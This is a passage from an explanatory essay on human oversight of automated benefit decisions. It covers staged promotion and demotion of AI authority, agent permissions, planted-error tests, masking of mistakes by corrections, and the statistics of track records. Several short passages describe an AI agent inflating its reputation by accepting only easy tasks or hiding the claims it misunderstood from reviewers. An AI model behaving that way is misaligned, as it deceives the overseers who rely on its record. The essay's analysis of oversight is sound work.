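Overseers sometimes do catch mistakes in practice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how staff in Allegheny County use child welfare risk scores when deciding whether to investigate a call to the hotline. A technical fault had made the system display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they could also draw on the caller's account and the family's records. The study covers only one office, but the staff were making actual decisions about families.

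The benefits office could give its caseworkers the same advantage by having them read the tenant's documents and form a view before they see the recommendation, but this takes time. The AEPD gives the example of an official who would have to read 21 pages a minute to check 100 reports of 100 pages every day. If one caseworker had to check all 1,000 of the office's claims each month, she would have about nine minutes for each. That might be enough for a tenant with one employer and a standard lease, but not for one with three irregular incomes.

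She also needs to know the benefit rules, understand where the software tends to fail, and be free to disagree with it. The AEPD warns that an organisation's investment in a system can discourage staff from questioning it. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties while checking, and authority for staff to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. For decisions with serious effects, it recommends that at least two people check independently. If each catches 60% of mistakes, and one missing a mistake doesn't make the other more likely to miss it, together they catch 84%. In practice they will probably catch fewer, because the same recommendation can mislead both.

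The office can measure whether the check works by planting mistakes, as the EDPS also suggests, provided they affect no real person. Suppose it plants 20 wrong recommendations among invented claims and caseworkers catch 12. The best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 200 planted mistakes and 120 caught, the range narrows to about 53–67%. The office could run this test before launch rather than rely on the manager's assurance that her staff are careful.

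Staff who check decisions would have to be tested more than once, because people can lose skills they stop using. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of examinations done without it afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop, but it supports the EDPS's advice to test staff regularly without the system.

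Proper checking can also use up much of the time the software was meant to save. Suppose a caseworker needs 30 minutes to decide a claim alone. If a real check takes 20 minutes, the software saves about 167 hours on 1,000 claims, compared with about 467 hours if she only glances at the recommendation for 2 minutes. A vendor may quote the 467 hours while the manager promises the council 20-minute checks. Reviewers should ask for both figures together.

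### What a check can and can't replace

A good human check can shorten a prior review. If a mistake is visible in a single file and staff have the time and evidence to find it, reviewers don't need to predict every way the software could fail. A caseworker who phones a tenant about an implausible income may solve a problem that no impact assessment would have listed. If tests show that caseworkers catch nearly all such mistakes, reviewers can reasonably accept more uncertainty about the software.

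A person who checks each decision can miss faults that don't appear in any single file. The hospital program that predicted cost instead of illness gave each patient a plausible score, and the doctors who could override its rankings corrected little of the bias. A caseworker reviewing one claim at a time also can't decide whether the town should profile tenants for fraud or which measure of fairness it should use. Someone has already made those choices before she opens the first file, and disagreeing with them isn't part of her job.

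## What stages have been proposed for widening a system's authority?

The benefits manager has options between having a caseworker check every claim and letting the software decide them all. She could start by giving it work in which its mistakes harm nobody, then widen its authority as the evidence improves. Proposals for doing this differ in detail, but most fit a common design with five stages. The system and the office must meet a condition, called a gate, before the system moves to the next stage. The design also needs rules for taking authority back, called demotion.

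### Five stages at the benefits office

The table applies this design to the benefits office. It leaves out exact pass marks, which depend on how many claims the office can test.

| Stage | What the software may do | Gate to the next stage | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Process real claims while caseworkers decide them without seeing its output | It makes no more mistakes than caseworkers do, overall or for any large group of tenants | The software reads records it doesn't need, so the office stops the trial |
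| Recommendation | Suggest an outcome, which a caseworker considers before deciding | Caseworkers notice most of the mistakes that the office plants | Caseworkers start to miss planted mistakes |
| Action after approval | Prepare the letter and payment, which go out once a caseworker approves them | Second checks find few errors in approved claims, and a named official accepts responsibility | Errors or successful appeals rise above a set rate |
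| Action within limits | Approve routine claims below a set amount without a caseworker | Random checks find few wrong payments, and the town council agrees to each new kind of claim | Wrong payments exceed a set total, or the vendor changes the model |
| Wider action under audit | Decide more kinds of claim, while auditors check a sample afterwards | None | An audit finds a serious fault, or the benefit rules change |

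In shadow mode, a wrong decision can't harm a tenant, but the software still uses her records. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check partly because it processed so much personal data to find a few irregularities, and that objection would also apply to a trial that had no effect on claims. The office therefore has to decide before the first stage whether using the records is justified. Shadow mode also can't show how caseworkers will react to the software's recommendations.

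The second and third stages can look alike because a caseworker makes the decision in both. But at the third stage the letter is already written and the caseworker can agree with one click, so the gate between the two stages tests the caseworkers as well as the software.

The software gets decision authority only at the fourth stage, when payments go out without anyone approving them. The limits keep it away from difficult claims and cap the damage it can do. For example, the office might let it approve claims of up to $900 a month from tenants with one employer and a standard lease. If it approves 400 of these a month and overpays 2% of them by an average of $150, the mistakes cost the town $1,200 a month. The council can decide whether that is acceptable before the software sends any payments.

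### How quickly to take authority back

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes that an agent should lose authority quickly and regain it slowly. The proposal is an individual's draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, where it has no formal standing. If an agent fails one check, it immediately needs closer oversight for that kind of action. Oversight relaxes only after the agent's pass rate has stayed above a threshold for several rounds of checks. Zagarella's reason is that missing a dangerous failure is far worse than some temporary extra checking.

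However, withdrawing authority after any single failure doesn't suit routine work. If the benefits software gets 1% of claims wrong and staff check 50 claims a week, they will find at least one mistake in about two weeks out of five. The software would rarely keep its authority for long, even if caseworkers made far more mistakes. A single failure should be enough when it is severe, such as wrongly stopping the payments of a tenant who faces eviction. For smaller mistakes, the office should set a maximum error rate.

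Extra checking can also take a lot of staff time. If the software approves 400 claims a month and each would take a caseworker 30 minutes, a demotion suddenly adds 200 hours of work a month. If the office no longer has the staff to do it, tenants will wait for their money, and the manager will have a strong reason to keep using software that she knows is faulty.

### Levels that depend on the evidence so far

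*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels of authority for AI in medicine. At the first, an AI assistant compares the output of a conventional rule-based program with what is known about the patient and alerts staff to discrepancies. At the second, it can also suggest alternatives and rank which cases need attention, but people review everything it produces. At the third, it takes a direct part in a few clearly defined tasks under continued supervision. No level allows full autonomy. Each level permits only what the evidence so far supports, so a hospital with good evidence about alerts may use the assistant only for alerts.

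The requirements for moving between these levels are less precise. The assistant needs "confirmed reliability" to reach the second level and convincing evidence of safe, stable behaviour to reach the third, but two hospitals could disagree about what counts as convincing. Zabolotnii and colleagues usefully point out that measuring average performance isn't enough, because a system can perform acceptably on average and still be dangerous if its worst errors occur in high-risk cases. The benefits office could overlook this if it gave more authority to software that was right about 97% of claims but wrong about most tenants with rent arrears.

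Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a more exact scheme. Their agent learns from a particular professional and gains authority one skill at a time. For each skill, it first only observes, then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, then prepares work that a person must approve before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The benefits software could therefore act alone in calculating an award from one payslip, while a caseworker still reviewed every draft about whether two tenants were a couple.

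A person's permission is enough to start the drafts. After that, the agent moves up a tier only if

correction rate now < correction rate three batches earlier

correction rate now ≤ a set limit

a person authorises the move

If the organisation also has a reliable way to score quality, enough of the agent's work must reach a minimum score. Suppose the office groups the software's drafts into batches of 200 and sets the limit for corrections at 3%. Caseworkers correct 16 drafts (8%) in one batch and 5 (2.5%) three batches later. The software now meets both numerical conditions, so the manager can decide whether to promote it. The skill automatically loses authority if corrections rise above a set rate or the work becomes too unlike what the agent has seen before.

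Under the first condition, a faultless skill never qualifies for promotion, because the rate can't fall if caseworkers find nothing to correct in any batch. An organisation could solve this by dropping the condition once the rate is well below the limit.

A low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped reading, so Weber and Taneja recommend planting mistakes to check whether reviewers catch them. The problem gets worse after the last promotion, because nobody then reviews the work before it takes effect. Corrections may fall because fewer people are looking, and the automatic demotion depends partly on those corrections. The office would have to keep checking a random sample for that rule to work.

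Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, also ran a small trial with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. One AI model wrote answers based on a professional's published methods, and another scored the answers on six qualities. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when the system received an organised account of the methods rather than just the raw documents. It fell to 0.930 when the questions moved to a new topic, and recovered when the system changed how it produced answers. The trial suggests that an organisation can notice a decline in quality and respond to it, but it didn't test whether any promotion or demotion was correct.

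### More authority as a new decision

The ExxonMobil framework by Zheng and colleagues, which separates capability from permission, works in the opposite direction. It defines five levels and starts from the highest one that a system's capability allows. At the first level, the system does a single task when someone calls it. At the second, it advises; at the third, it carries out several steps under supervision; at the fourth, it pursues goals within fixed constraints; and at the fifth, it acts alone under policies people have set in advance. Reviewers ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the company has to redesign the application before using it.

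Starting a new system at the top makes caution harder, because someone has to identify a risk before lowering its authority. An apprentice starts at the bottom and has no authority until someone finds a reason to grant it. Zheng and colleagues expect most systems to end up at the three lowest levels, so ExxonMobil may still be cautious in practice.

Under their framework, a promotion may also depend on the organisation. The company could at first let the system that repairs drilling data only recommend repairs, then let it carry them out under supervision once staff were better able to reverse a bad one, even though the software was no more capable than before. Similarly, the benefits office might have to be able to restore a wrongly stopped payment within a day before it gave the software more authority.

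Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes that managers record the authority they grant to software in a "delegation contract", an internal document with no legal force. It names one piece of work and the version of the software that does it. It also states what the software may and may not do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must pass a case to a person, and who can suspend it.

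Holmström's main example is software that answers customers' questions about bills. In the first of three tiers, it drafts replies for staff to send. In the second, it can send a standard reply about an invoice if the account records match and nothing suggests hardship, fraud or a repeated complaint. In the third, it can close a narrow class of routine cases without prior approval, but it still can't waive a charge. Moving up a tier is "a new authorization decision", and managers need evidence from that particular work to make it.

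He has good reason to insist on this. In an experiment he cites, management consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on tasks that suited it, but gave fewer correct answers on a task that didn't. Newer models can do more, but an organisation still can't assume that software that reads payslips well will also recognise when a tenant's income is about to change.

An accountable manager and a business owner must sign every contract. From the second tier, technical staff and risk or legal specialists must also sign. The organisation reviews the contract after a change to the model, its instructions, its data or the relevant policy, and after an incident or an unexplained change in how often staff overrule the software. Holmström considers capable software without clear terms the most dangerous combination, because its success encourages managers to use it more widely. This seems right,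 but he illustrates the contract with an example and does not test it in a company.

### Permissions for AI agents

A delegation contract is easiest to write for software that makes the same few decisions every day. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list its decisions in advance. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet describes two agents that the start-up Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The agents set prices, dealt with suppliers and hired staff. The café's agent ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match the menu it had designed.

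Few managers would think to forbid this before the café opened. A spending limit on each order would have reduced the loss without anyone having to predict the mistake. Permissions for agents therefore have to cover the tools they can use, how much they can spend and the kinds of action they can take, especially irreversible ones.

Duet recommends a record called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, introduced in the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026). The profile lists what an agent may do in a particular setting, under what conditions and with what oversight. The same agent could have one profile for drafting letters and a much narrower one for changing claims.

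*Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that ordinary computer permissions are too crude for AI agents because they assume fixed users and explicit requests, whereas agents need authority that expires and that they can pass on in a narrower form. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, develops similar ideas in more detail. For sensitive work, an agent would get access only when it needed it and lose it when the task ended. If it passed part of the task to a second agent, it would pass on only the permissions that part required. For example, an agent that asked another to read a lease could give it access to that one document and no power to change the claim, so a hidden instruction in the lease could do much less damage.

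Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. An agent that can read tenants' files and email landlords could reveal a tenant's illness. Tomašev and colleagues suggest writing permission rules as code, so that an organisation can check their combined effect before using the agent.

If the office limits an agent to $500 per payment, it also needs to set a daily limit, because the agent could otherwise spend $50,000 in a hundred payments. Tomašev and colleagues would impose strict spending limits and human oversight on agents with little record of reliable work, and relax them as an agent's reputation improves. They acknowledge that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple tasks. A benefits agent could build an excellent record by passing every awkward claim to a caseworker, but that record would be a poor reason to let it decide those claims.

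Reversibility often matters more than the amount. An agent can delete a draft email but can't take back one it has sent. Tomašev and colleagues would let the system automatically reassign a failed task if it is reversible, but require it to stop or call a person if the task is critical and can't be undone. The office should judge reversibility by the effect on tenants, since a tenant may have spent an overpayment on food before the office asks for it back.

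Tomašev and colleagues also consider chains of agents that delegate to one another. At set points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. But an agent can't pay compensation, so the first option works only if the company behind it will pay.

If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, the system would immediately cancel its permissions and those of every agent it had delegated to. Someone would then have to do the work, so the paper suggests sometimes giving people tasks that an agent could have done, to maintain their skills. Like Holmström's contract, this design still needs to be tested in practice.

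Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from others. According to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*, deployers should consider an agent's access to data and outside systems, its autonomy and the complexity of its task, and give it only the permissions it needs. Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update in May added case studies and advice on automation bias and on systems with several agents. This is sensible advice for choosing an agent's first permissions, but Weber and Taneja consider such frameworks too general because they don't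 specify how an agent moves from one level of authority to the next.

### Do the gates ask about ethics?

The table compares the six proposals.

| Proposal | What the authority applies to | What justifies more authority | Where ethics comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | A clinical system, at three levels | Evidence of safe and stable behaviour | Patient safety and human accountability limit every level |
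| Weber and Taneja | Each skill, at four tiers | A low and falling correction rate, and a person's approval | Consent and a legal basis before the agent observes anyone |
| Zheng and colleagues | A whole application, at five levels | Acceptable risk, within the system's capability | The company's own risk questionnaire |
| Holmström | One piece of work, at three tiers | Evidence from that work, and signed approval | A separate impact assessment |
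| Singapore's framework | An agent's access, autonomy and task | The deployer's assessment of the risks | Human accountability for the agent |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Each task and permission | The agent's reputation, and how critical and reversible the task is | Human control and compulsory safety checks |

Most of these gates measure performance. ExxonMobil's comes closest to an ethics gate, because reviewers can find the risk unacceptable at every level. Whether they consider the people affected depends on the company's questionnaire, which could focus on risks to the company. Weber and Taneja require a person's approval, so a manager could refuse a promotion because it was unfair, but she could also approve it after looking only at the correction rate.

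Holmström deliberately leaves wider ethical questions to impact assessments. His contract can protect vulnerable customers by requiring that their cases go to staff, but the template has no space to record whether the arrangement treats customers fairly. If the office completed an impact assessment when the software only made recommendations, the office might not reopen it when the software started to send payments.

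Ethical questions change as authority increases. Suppose the benefits software is ready to move from acting after approval to acting within limits. Second checks show that approved claims are almost always correct, so it passes on performance. But tenants with one employer will get their money within a day, while those with irregular incomes wait for a caseworker, and the town has to decide whether that is fair. It also has to decide whether to demand overpayments back, since nobody will see them before they go out. Both questions mattered less when a caseworker handled every claim.

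A review of both performance and ethics before a system is given more authority would need evidence that accuracy tests don't provide, such as waiting times for different groups, complaints, appeals and interviews with tenants. Someone who isn't responsible for the backlog should judge that evidence, and high accuracy shouldn't make up for an ethical failure. Canada's questionnaire shows the danger of adding all the scores into one total, because an unrelated privacy measure can earn the point that lets software refuse claims.

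The reviewers must also be able to decide that the software will never go beyond its current stage. For example, the council might accept automatic approvals but never automatic refusals, however accurate the software became.

If each of four gates required a full three-month review, the reviews would add a year. The office can save most of that time by reconsidering only the questions whose answers change with the new authority.

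### Creep, ambition and unread approvals

One objection to stages is that a system's authority can grow without a formal move to the next stage. Holmström warns that screen design often causes this. Suppose the benefits software is officially at the third stage, where a caseworker approves each claim, and the office adds a button that approves 50 routine claims at once. The software now in effect decides those claims, although the office still officially records them as human decisions.

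The office could make every permission expire after six months unless someone renewed it, and treat a change to the approval screen as a change in authority. Neither measure is foolproof, because renewals can become routine too. Even if technical limits stop the software from sending a letter itself, a caseworker may still approve one without reading it, so the office would still have to measure how long caseworkers spend on claims and how many planted mistakes they catch.

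Stages can also make full autonomy look like the goal. Zabolotnii and colleagues say it is dangerous in healthcare to treat autonomy as the natural next step for a system that performs well. Other proposals use language that encourages this, such as the comparison to an apprentice, who is expected to graduate. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages as an "evolutionary path" towards autonomy. It says that progress should depend on demonstrated reliability and that organisations should be able to reverse it. Even so, a manager whose software has spent two years at the second stage may feel that her project has stalled.

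The office can reduce this pressure by choosing the highest acceptable stage before it begins, and by treating software that stays at that stage as a success. ExxonMobil's two systems are useful precedents, since the company uses both below their capability. The council should still be able to raise the limit, because tenants are also harmed if caseworkers keep making mistakes that the software would avoid. But it should do so openly and explain why, rather than let the manager treat each good result as permission to give the software more authority.

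Finally, approvals can multiply until nobody reads them. If an AI agent takes 12 steps to process a claim and a caseworker has to approve each one, 1,000 claims a month require 12,000 approvals. Even at 30 seconds each, they take 100 hours, and she is unlikely to think carefully about the last few thousand. If she has to approve only 200 refusals and 50 changes to tenants' bank details, she can spend 24 minutes on each in the same 100 hours.

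Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend letting agents do low-risk work without interruption and asking people to think more carefully when a case is uncertain or unusual. This depends on knowing which cases are uncertain, and they note that AI models are often confident when wrong. If the benefits agent alone decided which claims to show a caseworker, it might never show her the ones it had misunderstood. The office should therefore have her review certain categories of claims, such as refusals, and a random sample of those the agent considers routine.

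## How much evidence justifies giving a system more authority?

Suppose the benefits software has processed 250 claims and second checks have found no mistakes. The manager now wants it to send payments without a caseworker's approval. This record doesn't show that the software's error rate is zero, because software that got one claim in 500 wrong would probably also have gotten all 250 right. The town council needs to know how often the software could fail and still plausibly produce the same record.

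### What 250 correct claims prove

Call the failure rate p, and assume that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The software gets a single claim right with probability 1 − p, and n claims in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate so high that it would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound, which satisfies

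(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have had more than 30 cases without a disastrous complication.

For 250 claims without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%. If the software approved 400 claims a month, it could make nearly five wrong payments a month, and that rate would still be consistent with its perfect record.

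The true rate is probably lower than the bound. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which gives 0.16% here, or about two wrong payments every three months. They consider the rule of three too pessimistic for comparing two procedures. In one of their examples, a hospital has had two complications in 500 feeding tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. A radiologist then starts to check each tube's position on an X-ray, and the next 125 insertions have no complications. The rule of three shows only that the new rate is below 2.4%, while the best estimate is 0.32%, which suggests an improvement. But this is weak evidence, because even at the old rate the hospital would have had a 61% chance of 125 insertions without a complication. The benefits office could use the best estimate to budget for overpayments, but it should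 use the bound when a mistake could make someone lose her home.

The amount of evidence the office needs depends on the failure rate the council will accept.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Correct claims needed, with no mistakes | Time at 400 claims a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | Under a week |
| 1% | 300 | About three weeks |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | Seven and a half months |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | More than six years |

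The software can make some mistakes and still qualify for more authority. One mistake in 250 claims raises the bound to about 1.9%. If caseworkers get 6% of claims wrong, the software could make eight mistakes in 250 and still demonstrate a lower error rate. The council should choose the acceptable error rate before it sees the results, and set a much lower one for wrongful refusals than for small overpayments.

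### Ten claims from a minority

Suppose that 10 of the 250 claims came from members of an ethnic minority, and the software got all ten right. Ten cases are too few for the 3/n approximation, so the office has to solve the original equation, which gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. The test therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that the software gets a quarter of this group's claims wrong.

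A failure rate of 26% among the minority is compatible with the bound of 1.2% for all tenants, because the minority makes up only 4% of the sample and would add about one percentage point to the overall rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for monitoring drugs, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as those defined by age or gender. Accepting less certainty doesn't help much, since the bound for ten clean cases is still 15% at 80% confidence.

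To reach a bound of 1.2% for the minority, the office would need about 250 of the group's claims. The group files only 4% of all claims, so these would take more than six months to arrive. The office could instead take them from its ten years of past claims and have experienced staff decide them again. If it can't find enough, it could leave the group's claims to caseworkers, but the group would then wait longer for their money than other tenants because the office has seen too few of their claims. Sorting claims by ethnicity may also be unlawful.

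### Failures too rare to wait for

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

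Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. It would cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would have only about a 22% chance of causing none. If deaths occur, the fleet has to drive much further. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to compare injury rates.

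A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in less than seven weeks, but it would expose the public to the risk the test was meant to measure. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release, and they call for other testing methods and for regulations that adapt as evidence arrives. Waiting for proof also does harm if the cars would have saved lives. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, ask how to trade small short-term risks for larger long-term gains. The argument against waiting is strongest where people currently do the task badly and the system's mistakes will lead to improvements.

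The benefits office can sometimes avoid the wait by testing the cases that matter most. Suppose the council wants fewer than 1 claim in 10,000 to end in a wrongful refusal that leads to eviction, and only 1% of claims come from tenants close to eviction. If the software decides 300 of those tenants' claims without an error, its failure rate among them is below about 1%, which is about 1 in 10,000 of all claims. The office would learn as much about this harm from those 300 old claims as from 30,000 ordinary ones. But it has to know which tenants are close to eviction, and it may overlook some who never told anyone.

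### A weight that changes with the evidence

The rule of three helps with a single yes-or-no decision about authority. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, a preprint, proposes adjusting authority continuously instead. An organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from an established method it has already validated:

final decision = w × AI recommendation + (1 − w) × established recommendation

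The weight w is the AI's share of authority, from 0 to 1. For example, if an established method would put 40% of a fund into shares and the AI recommends 80%, a w of 0.25 means the fund puts in 50%.

To set w, the policy first estimates the state of the market. Suppose it puts the chance of a crisis at 20%, and the AI's reading of the latest news favours a crisis over a calm market by 7 to 3. Under Bayes' rule, the policy multiplies each earlier probability by the new evidence, which gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for a crisis and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for calm. The chance of a crisis is now 0.14 / 0.38, or 37%. The policy then calculates a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

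uncertainty × (1 + recent change in beliefs) × expected loss

If the fund would lose 10% in a crisis and nothing in a calm market, the news raises this figure from about 0.014 to 0.038. The policy then chooses the weight with the best expected result, now and later, after subtracting penalties. These penalties apply to financial risk, giving the AI authority when Belief-at-Risk is high, departing from the established method, and intervening.

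Dixon tested the policy on simulated markets, with 500 runs for each kind of AI. The table gives average yearly growth.

| Quality of the AI | Established method alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, and eventually failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy prevented most of the damage from a bad or failing AI, but also much of the gain from a good one. In a separate comparison with five simpler rules, it ranked first in three of four situations. However, the scoring favored policies that balanced benefit and caution, which this one was designed to do.

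The other tests used historical market data and stored AI outputs, some of which Dixon deliberately degraded. As the evidence improved from degraded to original, the AI's average share of authority rose from 0.262 to 0.761, but the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 1.540 to −0.077. Dixon counts the rise in authority as support for the policy and doesn't claim that the policy is a good investment strategy. An organisation that gave an AI more authority while its results got worse would have good reason to doubt its measure of evidence. Nobody has reported using the policy for live decisions.

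The policy also depends on the penalty for Belief-at-Risk, which the organisation has to choose because evidence can't determine it. When Dixon raised this penalty from 0.5 to 2.5 and changed nothing else, the AI's average authority fell from 0.746 to 0.539. In a benefits office, the tenants bear much of the risk.

Blending a system's decision with a person's also works better for investments than for benefits. If the software would refuse a tenant and the caseworker would pay her $800 a month, a payment of $400 is wrong according to both.

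### Corrections that hide mistakes

Before the software acts alone, caseworkers correct some of its mistakes, so the letters that tenants receive are more accurate than the software. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, another preprint, calls the resulting confusion masking. If people catch a fixed share of the mistakes, then

delivered accuracy = software's accuracy + (1 − software's accuracy) × share of mistakes caught

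Azevedo measures masking by dividing delivered accuracy, which includes people's corrections, by the agent's own accuracy. In the paper's example, an agent is right 66.7% of the time and people catch 70% of its mistakes. Delivered accuracy is therefore 90%, which makes the agent look 35% more accurate than it is. If the benefits manager removed the caseworkers because of that 90%, wrong decisions would rise from 100 to 333 per 1,000 claims.

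The index can make masking look harmless when the software is accurate. If the software is right 97% of the time and the caseworkers are the same, delivered accuracy is 99.1% and the index is only 1.02. Yet removing the caseworkers would more than triple mistakes, from 9 to 30 per 1,000. The office should therefore compare mistakes rather than accuracy.

Masking can also hide a decline in the software's accuracy. Suppose it falls from 90% to 80% after an update, while caseworkers become more careful and catch 85% of mistakes instead of 70%. Delivered accuracy stays at 97%, and a manager who looks only at that figure will see no reason to reduce the software's authority.

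Azevedo recommends recording results both before and after correction, and basing authority on the uncorrected results. The office can save each recommendation before a caseworker changes it, but to find the mistakes she missed, someone has to decide a sample of claims independently. The office can also plant mistakes to estimate what share of real ones caseworkers catch. If they catch 60% of the planted mistakes and have corrected 15 claims in 500, the software probably got about 25 wrong.

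Missed mistakes also raise the bound given by the rule of three. If caseworkers catch only 60% of mistakes, the bound after 250 claims without a correction is 2% rather than 1.2%. For the ten claims from the minority, it would be 43%.

The paper's broader theory aims to use the least oversight that still meets a quality target. One useful result gives the share of decisions people must check:

(target accuracy − software's accuracy) / (software's mistakes × share caught)

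Suppose the software is right 97% of the time and the target is 99%. If caseworkers catch 80% of the mistakes in the claims they check, they must check 0.02 / (0.03 × 0.8), or 83%, of all claims. If they catch only 60%, the result is 111%, so even checking every claim wouldn't be enough. The office would then need better software, better checks or a lower target.

The theory is less convincing about which work to delegate. Its formula gives the largest share of supervised work to tasks the agent gets right about 75% of the time, and less to tasks it almost always gets right, because reviewers rarely find mistakes in those. This makes sense as advice about where to put reviewers, but the benefits office would want to give the software the tasks it does best.

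Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before people must intervene, by dividing its margin above the quality target by how fast quality falls. If the software is two percentage points above its target and loses half a point a month, it can run for four months. In the paper's simulations, the formula overestimated the time by about 20%, so the office should intervene earlier than the formula indicates.

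In other simulations, judging agents by their corrected results gave them 36% too much authority. Azevedo also applied the theory to a reconstructed software-development process with 2,400 items, but not to a system in live use. The simulations rest on the theory's own assumptions, so they show that it is consistent, not that it describes real offices. The theory treats each result as either right or wrong, so a misspelt name could count as much as a wrongful eviction. It also assumes that people always catch the same share of mistakes, although experiments on automation bias suggest people often accept a machine's wrong suggestions.

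### Why a clean record can mislead

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which advises medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. A benefits office that counts only successful appeals will miss tenants who were wrongly refused and never appealed. It will also miss tenants who lose their flats in the third month if it checks claims for only one month.

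Managers start with easy claims, as the staged design recommends, but the resulting record applies only to those claims. If the software is wrong about 0.5% of simple claims and 10% of complicated ones, it has a 29% chance of getting all of 250 simple claims right. That record provides almost no evidence about how it would handle a tenant with three irregular incomes. A system that chooses its own tasks could likewise build its record on easy ones, so Azevedo suggests requiring it to cover a minimum amount of useful work.

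How the office counts matters too. If the manager restarts the count at zero after every mistake and waits for 250 correct claims in a row, software that is wrong 2% of the time will pass after about 7,800 claims on average, or eight months if it processes every claim. A vendor can get such a run sooner by testing twenty versions and showing the office only the best result. The office should set the number of claims in advance, count every mistake and ask how many versions the vendor tried.

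Conditions also change. In a comment quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A new rent limit or mass redundancies could give the benefits software claims unlike any it has processed. Azevedo's model gives old results less weight over time, so a system's recorded accuracy drifts back towards a cautious starting value unless new checks support it. With the paper's example settings, an agent that is right 80% of the time gets credit for only 67%. This gives managers a reason to keep checking, though it may seem harsh.

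A new version of the model raises a similar problem. If the office receives 1,000 claims a month and the vendor replaces the model every three months, each version can process at most about 3,000 claims, so the bound can't fall below 0.1%. The office can rerun its old claims on the new version, which takes little work and will catch many faults. It should withhold some of those claims from the vendor, because a model trained on them will do better on them than on new ones.

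People also adapt to the software as it succeeds, which changes the conditions under which it succeeded. Landlords may learn which wording in a lease gets a claim approved, and some will use it whether or not it is true. Caseworkers may check less carefully as the software's record improves, so they miss more errors and the record looks even better.

A long track record on varied claims, checked by people who didn't know the software's answer, is still better evidence than a vendor's promises or a manager's impression. But the number of claims shouldn't by itself determine how much authority the software gets, because 3,000 easy claims may be weaker evidence than 300 difficult ones.

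### Faults that no count of errors reveals

Suppose the town pays housing benefit only to tenants whose landlord has signed a form. Some landlords refuse to sign because they don't declare the rent for tax. The software correctly refuses every tenant without a signature, and after 30,000 claims it has made no mistakes. Its failure rate is almost certainly below 1 in 10,000, but it has refused help to hundreds of people because their landlords wouldn't sign.

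Testers count a system's mistakes by comparing its decisions with a standard of correctness, so the count can't show that the standard is wrong. A tester who checked Robodebt's sums would have found no fault in the demand for A$5,850 in the earlier example, because the system averaged the woman's income as its designers intended.

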